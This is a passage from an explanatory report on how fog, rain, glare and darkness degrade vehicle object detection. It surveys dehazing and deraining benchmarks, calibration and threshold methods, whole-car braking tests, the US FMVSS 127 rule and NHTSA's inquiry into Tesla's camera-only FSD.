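| Haze remover | Similarity, indoor images | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2 | SSD-300 | SSD-512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 37.6 | 40.4 | 50.3 | 55.6 |
| BCCR | 0.791 | 41.6 | 40.7 | 51.6 | 57.2 |
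| MSCNN | 0.810 | 41.3 | 40.8 | 51.8 | 56.9 |
| DehazeNet | 0.847 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 50.1 | 55.4 |
| AOD-Net | 0.850 | 37.5 | 40.5 | 49.8 | 55.3 |
| GRM | 0.855 | 28.9 | 29.4 | 35.6 | 39.2 |

GRM restored the indoor images most faithfully by this measure but harmed detection by far the most. FVR, the remover with the lowest similarity, also lowered all four detection scores, so lower similarity didn't reliably mean better detection. Even the best removers improved detection by only 0.4 to 4 points.

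People's ratings of the cleaned images only partly matched the detection results. The team asked 100 people to compare cleaned versions of ten real hazy photographs, and they rated MSCNN best for both clearness and realism. MSCNN also did well in detection, but BCCR helped the detectors about as much and came second to last for clearness and third to last for realism.

### Rain removal usually lowers the score

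Li, Araujo and colleagues (2019) built two test sets for rain in *Single Image Deraining*. One has 2,495 images from car cameras, mostly with drops on the lens. The other has 2,048 images from 154 traffic surveillance cameras, which have lower resolution and often mist over. They tested five rain-removal methods with four detectors trained on COCO. Removing the rain lowered the detection score in 35 of the 40 combinations of method, detector and test set.

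Eleven people also compared cleaned versions of 11 other photographs that showed rain and mist. The table lists their ratings, where higher is better, and the mAP for two of the detectors.

| Rain remover | Human rating | YOLOv3, car cameras | YOLOv3, surveillance | Faster R-CNN, car cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 16.5 |
| JORDER | 0.70 | 26.7 | 20.5 | 17.0 |
| DDN | 0.90 | 26.2 | 21.8 | 18.4 |
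| CGAN | 1.22 | 23.8 | 18.7 | 23.4 |
| DID-MDN | 1.40 | 24.6 | 21.5 | 16.1 |

People preferred every cleaned version to the rainy original, but YOLOv3 did best on the originals. Li, Araujo and colleagues suggest that the rain removers erase details that detectors need, because the removers were not trained to help detection. Faster R-CNN is the exception, since its score on the car images rose by almost seven points after CGAN cleaned them. The team discount this result because Faster R-CNN had the lowest score on the untouched images.

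The results may also have been poor because the removers were trained on a different kind of rain from the kind in the images. According to the paper, the team cleaned the car images, which mostly show drops, with removers trained on rain and mist, and the misty surveillance images with removers trained on drops.

Later tests of rain removal gave conflicting results. *UG2+ Track 2* (2019) reports that almost all the rain removers it covers worsened detection on a hidden test set. In *Towards Unified Deep Image Deraining* (2023), every remover improved YOLOv3's precision on a set called BDD350, but some of the newest lost their advantage quickly when the test required more exact boxes. The two tests used different images and mostly different removers, so the newer methods may be better, or BDD350 may just suit them.

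### Image-adaptive YOLO

An image-cleaning model trained to make images look good to people may discard details that a detector needs. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2021) therefore trained the cleaning step and the detector together in *Image-Adaptive YOLO for Object Detection in Adverse Weather Conditions*.

Their system shrinks each picture to 256 × 256 pixels and passes it to a small network with 165,000 parameters, which chooses the settings of six ordinary filters: fog removal, white balance, gamma (a brightness curve), contrast, tone and sharpening. The system then applies the filters to the full-size picture, and YOLOv3 detects objects in the result. Each filter's output changes smoothly with its settings, so the detector's errors can pass back through the filters to train the small network. Training needs labeled boxes around objects but no clear version of each foggy picture.

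The fog filter relies on the dark channel, the observation that almost every small patch of a clear outdoor photograph has a pixel close to black in at least one colour. Fog brightens that pixel, so its brightness indicates how thick the fog is. If m is the lowest colour value in the patch, as a share of the fog's brightness in that colour, the filter estimates

t = 1 − ω·m

and the network chooses ω for each picture. Suppose A is 0.8, m is 0.5 and a pixel has a brightness of 0.5. With ω = 1, t is 0.5 and the pixel darkens to 0.8 − 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.20. With ω = 0.6, t is 0.7 and the pixel darkens only to 0.37. With ω = 0, the filter does nothing.

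Liu and colleagues trained their system on Pascal VOC photographs, adding artificial fog at random to two thirds of them. The table compares its mAP with that of other systems built on YOLOv3.

| System | Training images | Clear | Artificial fog | RTTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Clear | 70.1 | 31.1 | 28.8 |
| YOLOv3 | Clear and foggy | 64.1 | 63.4 | 30.8 |
| GridDehaze haze remover, then YOLOv3 | Clear | | 58.2 | 31.4 |
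| DSNet, which learns haze removal and detection together | Clear and foggy | 53.3 | 67.4 | 28.9 |
| Image-adaptive YOLO | Clear and foggy | 73.2 | 72.0 | 37.1 |

On RTTS, a set of real hazy images, the filters add 6.3 points to a plain detector trained on the same images. They add 9.1 points on clear images, which suggests that much of the benefit is a general improvement rather than fog removal. A version without the fog filter still scored 35.0 on RTTS.

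The baseline detector for image-adaptive YOLO was also weak. SSD-512 had already scored 55.6 on the untouched RTTS photographs in tests by Li, Ren and colleagues, compared with 37.1 for image-adaptive YOLO. The most likely reason is that Liu and colleagues trained YOLOv3 from random weights on about 8,000 photographs, while SSD normally starts from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. Their result shows that learned filters can help a weak detector, but not how much they would help a strong one.

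The gain in darkness was smaller. On ExDark, image-adaptive YOLO scored 40.4, against 37.0 for YOLOv3 trained on the same artificially darkened images. Brightening the images first with a separate program, Zero-DCE, lowered the score of the detector trained on normal images from 36.4 to 34.4. The filters add 13 milliseconds per image, bringing the total to 44 milliseconds on an Nvidia V100 data-centre chip.

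*ERUP-YOLO* (2024) replaces the six filters with simpler ones that need no adjustment for each kind of weather, and reports the highest accuracy among image-adaptive methods built on YOLOv3. *Learning Unpaired Image Dehazing with Physics-based Rehazy Generation* (2025) trains a haze remover without paired clear and hazy pictures, and still uses detection on RTTS as one of its tests. Methods from 2026 relight dark photographs before detection or, like FR-DETR, move the filtering inside the detector.

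### What average precision hides

All of these results are average precision scores, so they don't show how many pedestrians a car would miss at the one confidence threshold it uses.

Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, list problems with average precision. Precision-recall curves with different shapes can have the same area under them, and average precision never falls when a detector adds boxes with very low scores. The one-stage detector ATSS returns about 86 boxes per COCO image, but the average image contains seven objects. The best threshold was about 0.3 for ATSS and 0.7 for Faster R-CNN, so using the same threshold for both would affect them very differently. At its best threshold, each detector kept about six boxes per image.

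They choose a threshold using the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP). It adds up the false boxes, the missed objects and a penalty between 0 and 1 for each correct box that fits loosely, then divides the sum by the total number of correct boxes, false boxes and missed objects. At an IoU requirement of 0.5, the penalty is 1 − (IoU − 0.5) / 0.5.

In the earlier example of four cars in fog, a confidence threshold of 0.5 leaves two correct boxes, one false box and two missed cars. The correct boxes have IoUs of 0.82 and 0.67, so their penalties are 0.36 and 0.67, and the error is (1 + 2 + 1.03) / 5 = 0.81. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increases the error to 0.87, and keeping all four boxes increases it to 0.84, so 0.5 is the best of the three settings.

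### Well-calibrated scores do not mean fewer misses

A threshold chosen on ordinary images may be wrong in new conditions. Oksuz and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on nuImages, a driving dataset, and set its thresholds on nuImages validation data. When they tested it on 45,000 BDD100K photographs, the LRP error rose from 54.3% to 73.1%. It reached 83.0% when they added noise, blur, artificial weather and other corruptions to the photographs.

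Most of the errors in the BDD100K test were misses. Taylor and colleagues cite results in which 58.1% of objects were missed and 13.2% of boxes were wrong. A box needed an IoU of only 0.1 to match an object, so loosely placed boxes can't explain the misses. The test pools all weather and also changes the cities and cameras, so it doesn't show how many of the errors the weather caused.

Calibrating the confidence scores did not fix this when Oksuz and colleagues tried it on Faster R-CNN. They consider a score calibrated if it equals the precision of the boxes with that score multiplied by the average IoU of the correct ones. If 90% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct and those have an average IoU of 0.8, the detector's performance is 0.72 and its calibration error is 0.08. Adjusting the scores with a linear formula cut the calibration error on BDD100K from 26.5% to 9.8%, but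 the LRP error stayed at 73.5% because the adjustment corrects the scores of existing boxes without finding new objects.

Calibration can appear to improve as detection gets worse. The corruptions lowered the adjusted detector's calibration error from 9.5% to 7.2% while its LRP error rose by ten points. Mahin and colleagues saw the same pattern with YOLO11m at night. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues also recalibrated the confidence scores on Foggy Cityscapes. This cut the calibration error from 18.5% to 10.0%, according to the summary by Taylor and colleagues, but fog still made the boxes less accurate.

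Oksuz and colleagues also let the detector reject a whole image if the average score of its three most confident boxes is low. This separates driving scenes from unrelated pictures very well. But in fog, three clearly visible cars would be enough for the detector to accept an image in which it had missed every pedestrian.

### Setting the threshold from a miss budget

Taylor and colleagues start from the share of objects a car may miss and work back to the threshold. They use conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets a threshold on labelled calibration images and limits the expected loss on new ones. The detector, YOLOv8x, stays unchanged. For each kind of weather they choose

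τ = the highest threshold for which [n / (n + 1)] × R(τ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration images in that weather, and α is the miss budget. R(τ) is the average, over those images, of the share of objects that have no matching box with a score of at least τ. The left-hand side is the average after adding one more image in which the detector misses everything. This allows for the next image being worse than the sample. With 100 calibration images and a budget of 20%, R can be at most 19.2%. With four images and the same budget, the detector can't miss any objects in them.

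A test on DAWN allowed the detector to miss up to 20% of objects and used 200 random splits of the images into calibration and test halves. With one threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit there in 98% of the splits. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the average miss rate in each between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

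Limiting misses at night produced far more false alarms. On BDD100K, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought misses back within the allowed limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car could not brake for each of these. Some, though probably not most, may be real objects that annotators failed to label.

The budget also limits only the average share of objects missed per image, so the detector can still miss everyone in a particular image. Each image counts equally, so missing the only pedestrian on an empty road counts as much as missing all ten cars on a busy one. Within an image, a missed pedestrian counts the same as a missed parked car.

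### Choosing the price instead

The miss budget leaves the number of false alarms to chance, so Taylor and colleagues propose setting the exchange rate directly. Let λ be the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss, and p the probability that a box contains a real object. Keeping the box costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λ·p. The cheaper choice is to keep the box whenever

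p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 10, the car keeps every box whose probability p is at least 9.1%. A model trained on 21,831 BDD100K images estimates p from the box's score, size, position and surroundings, and from other detector outputs.

The probabilities are accurate on BDD100K but too low in DAWN's fog, where 17% of the boxes with probabilities near the 9.1% limit contained real objects. The rule would therefore discard some boxes worth keeping. With errors weighted this way, separate thresholds for each kind of weather did about as well as a single threshold, giving 0.98 to 1.03 times the weighted error. Separate thresholds can keep missed objects within a set limit, but they don't make the detector better at telling objects from background.

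### When the next fog is different

The guarantee holds only if calibration and test images are exchangeable, meaning as alike as random draws from one pool. Splitting DAWN randomly into halves almost ensures this. Images from a car on the road often don't meet the condition, because fog lasts for many minutes and may be thicker than any in the calibration set. Thousands of video frames from one foggy drive also contain much less information than the same number of separate scenes. The theory can account for a difference between the two sets by loosening the limit, but the size of that difference is unknown in practice. Choosing the right threshold is also difficult when the car's camera can't reliably identify fog.

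Lowering the threshold helps only when the detector has already produced a usable box for the object, as it had in AegisBench's muddy water but not in its strongest low light. Taylor and colleagues kept boxes with scores as low as 0.001 and still found no matching box for 11% to 18% of objects, depending on the conditions. A 20% budget therefore leaves little room for further misses in the hardest conditions, which may be why meeting it causes so many false alarms at night. No threshold satisfies the formula for a 10% budget in any of these conditions.

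## Tests of finished cars and crash investigations

The software in a finished car detects objects, links the detections from frame to frame, compares them with readings from any other sensors, predicts where each object will go, and decides whether to warn the driver or brake. The driver can usually brake too. When a car hits a pedestrian in the dark, any of these steps may have failed, so a crash does not directly measure the detector's recall.

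Tracking can make up for many missed detections. Suppose a car analyses ten frames a second and its detector detects a pedestrian in only half of them. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian for a whole second would be 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Real misses are not independent, because whatever hides the pedestrian in one frame, such as a dark coat against a dark road, is usually still there in the next. The software may also need several detections in a row before it brakes.

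The faster a car is moving, the farther away it has to detect an object to stop in time. The distances below assume that the car takes half a second to confirm an object and apply the brakes, then slows at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 6 m | 8 m | 13 m |
| 45 mph | 10 m | 25 m | 35 m |
| 62 mph | 14 m | 48 m | 62 m |

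A car travelling at 25 mph can stop in time if it first detects a pedestrian at 20 m, but at 45 mph it needs much more distance. In the Ingolstadt fog hall, detectors' confidence scores for the dummy car began to fall at distances between 15 and 24 m.

### Pedestrian braking after dark

In 2019, the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, tested automatic pedestrian braking on four saloon cars from Chevrolet, Honda, Tesla and Toyota. In daylight, the cars avoided an adult dummy crossing the road in 40% of runs at 20 mph, but at 30 mph most hit it. AAA found the systems ineffective at night. The daylight failures show that darkness was not the only problem.

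Crash records show a similar pattern. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reported in 2022 that cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it. It found no difference on unlit roads at night. Such roads often have higher speed limits, so speed rather than darkness may explain some of the lost benefit.

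Later that year, IIHS began rating cars on a dark track. An adult dummy either crosses in front of the car as it travels at 12 and 25 mph or stands at the roadside as it travels at 25 and 37 mph. The testers use both low and high beams. Of the first 23 models, four earned the top rating and more than half earned the lowest rating or no credit.

In 2025, IIHS published a test of whether reflective clothing helps cars brake for pedestrians. Three cars drove at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the road, under different levels of street lighting. The dummy's outfits included black clothes, a reflective jacket and reflective strips. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, and reflective clothing tended to make their braking worse. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one.

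Reflective strips make a pedestrian much easier for a driver to notice, so this is another case of a detection system failing on something people see easily. The system may fail because bright strips on a dark figure look unlike the pedestrians in the training images, or because the software mistakes them for a road sign or a marker post. IIHS tested whole cars, so its results can't separate these explanations. A car that slows to 5 mph before impact also counts the same in a collision rate as one that never brakes.

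### Water on the windscreen

In 2021, AAA published tests of driver assistance in simulated rain. It sprayed water from a nozzle onto the windscreen while the car approached a stationary vehicle. The cars hit the vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. Lane-keeping systems let the car drift out of its lane in 69% of runs.

The spray wetted the glass in front of the camera but left the air and the road dry. The results therefore mostly show how drops on the windscreen affect the camera's view. They fit the earlier evidence that water on or near the lens does more harm than rain in the air. The test left out the longer braking distances and reflections of a wet road, so the results may understate the danger of real rain.

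### The American rule on braking in darkness

In 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, made night performance a legal requirement. Its Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) requires automatic emergency braking, including pedestrian braking, on new cars and light trucks. IIHS had asked for a test in darkness after its own research showed weak results at night, according to a statement by its president reported by Carrier Management (2024).

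According to the law firm Nelson Mullins, the standard requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It also requires the brakes to come on at higher speeds, where they may only soften the impact. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) gives the upper limits as 90 mph for vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians.

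Major carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests in which cars from the 2025 model year had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, but it gives no failure rates. The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal after public comment.

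NHTSA argues that carmakers need the extra time to make the systems reliable, and it has asked for evidence on false braking, which can cause crashes. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group finds it odd that the same government department is speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, had already asked a federal appeals court to review the rule.

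NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. A two-year delay would not necessarily mean twice that many deaths, because most new cars already have some form of automatic braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers now fit it to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States. Unlike that commitment, which concerns whether a car has the system, FMVSS 127 sets how well the system must work. The low-light results suggest that installed systems still fall well short of the standard.

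### A pedestrian detected 5.6 seconds before impact

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and its sensors had detected her before the crash.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At about 44 mph, that put the car roughly 110 m from her, about three times its stopping distance under the assumptions above. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing into the car's path. It detected the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

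In image-benchmark terms, much of this was a classification error, made worse by the tracker. A well-placed box with the wrong class would have counted as a miss on a benchmark, but a car could still have braked for an object of any class in its path. The crash is therefore poor evidence that darkness hid the pedestrian from the sensors.

### Nine Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns reduced visibility. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it at all times. FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and at the same time introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver.

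NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to Sriram and Shepardson of Reuters.

NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents that may be related. News reports differ on the number of injuries. The document's table lists two injury incidents but only one injured person, so NHTSA probably counted the fatal crash as an injury incident too.

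NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the collision. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes like these. NHTSA's closing summary states that in each of these additional crashes, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

That finding is the closest the inquiry comes to measuring detection, but it combines two different failures. FSD either never detected a vehicle, which may have been invisible to the detector, or detected it and then lost it, in which case the failure could lie in the detector, the tracker or a sudden change in the light. The finding also may not apply to all nine crashes, because it concerns vehicles and the fatal crash reportedly killed a pedestrian. *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reported that death on Electrek,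 a trade site openly critical of Tesla's approach.

The alleged defect is that FSD failed to detect its own impairment and warn the driver in time, rather than that it missed these vehicles. Impairment is hard to detect because a detector that finds nothing in a degraded image can give the same output as it would for an empty road. Taylor and colleagues also found that recognising fog from the image is unreliable.

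The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla's own analysis found that the update, if installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. It did not find that the update would have prevented them, and outsiders can't check the analysis. When NHTSA opened its engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

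Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

### Tesla's claim to have solved glare

In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the performance loss from glare. The name suggests that the software uses sensor readings closer to the RAW image. Such readings could help, but they can't undo saturation or remove the noise that glare adds.

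Tesla has not released the evidence that would show how well its system works. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep a presentation on the subject private. Two weeks later, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) stated that another Tesla response had no public version because the company claimed all of it was confidential.

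### What the regulator asked for in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 requests. In several of them, NHTSA asks for the kind of measurement that researchers make in fog halls and on image benchmarks.

| Subject | What Tesla must supply |
|---|---|
| Range | Greatest distances for detecting and classifying objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
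| Timing | Delay between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, and the driver getting an alert |
| Errors | Correct detections, false alarms and misses of the software that recognises poor visibility, with its thresholds |
| Training data | Number of images showing fog, glare and airborne dust |
| False braking | Changes made since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they led to more misses |

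The last row concerns the same trade-off between misses and false alarms that Taylor and colleagues measured with their night thresholds.

NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A car could detect poor visibility and still fail to get the driver's attention. In the letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they imply more capability than the system has. One is Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", made in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In an earlier letter, NHTSA had objected to messages implying that drivers did not need to watch the road continuously.

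NHTSA's inquiry leaves out much of what the image benchmarks cover, because NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car "cannot clear". According to a footnote, wipers and headlamps may clear ordinary rain and darkness. On ACDC, night reduced detectors' accuracy the most, and in both the AAA and IIHS tests, cars braked poorly for pedestrians in the dark even with headlamps on. The absence of ordinary night crashes from NHTSA's list is therefore not evidence that FSD handles darkness well.

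Tesla had to answer by 12 August 2026 or risk fines of up to $27,874 a day. On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including the crash data, the changes to false braking and the details of photon counting. The answers on detection range and visibility software errors were still due on 12 August. The analysis appears to still be open as of early December 2026. Electrek reports that NHTSA typically completes such an analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027.

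### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Most of Tesla's competitors give their self-driving systems additional sensors, according to InsideEVs. The argument for this is that different sensors fail in different conditions. Radar doesn't use visible light, so sun glare doesn't blind it, and its radio waves pass through fog and dust far better than light does. Vehicles also reflect these waves strongly, so losing sight of a vehicle ahead in glare or dust seems to be the kind of failure radar is most likely to prevent.

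Musk has defended relying on cameras by arguing that vision is much more precise than radar, and that a car with both needs a way to choose between them when their readings conflict. This is a real problem, because automotive radar also receives echoes from bridges, signs and parked cars, and software that ignores stationary echoes to avoid false braking may also ignore a stopped vehicle. Radar with finer resolution reduces the problem, but conflicting readings must still be combined.

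The sensor comparison by Bijelic and colleagues supports part of each case. Using all four sensors beat using the camera alone in every kind of weather, but removing lidar improved the results in dense fog. The benefit of extra sensors therefore depends on which sensors are added and how the software combines them.

Whole-car tests don't clearly show which sensors work best either. In the reflective clothing test, the Forester relied on a pair of cameras, while the CR-V and CX-5, which hit the dummy in most runs, combined a camera with radar. The cars differ in too many other ways for the results to show that cameras alone are better, but they do show that adding radar doesn't guarantee good pedestrian detection. Lidar didn't prevent the Tempe crash either, since the car detected the pedestrian in time but its software failed to use the detection.

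NHTSA has asked Tesla for all material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the title alone does not show how large that benefit was or whether it concerned fog, glare or something else.

The nine crashes can show that a camera-only system sometimes failed in poor visibility without warning its driver in time, but not that it crashes more often than a system with radar. There is no count of comparable crashes in radar-equipped cars, and no figure for how far either kind drives in fog, dust or glare. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for monthly mileage by model and driving mode but not by visibility, so even a complete answer would not give a crash rate for driving in fog.
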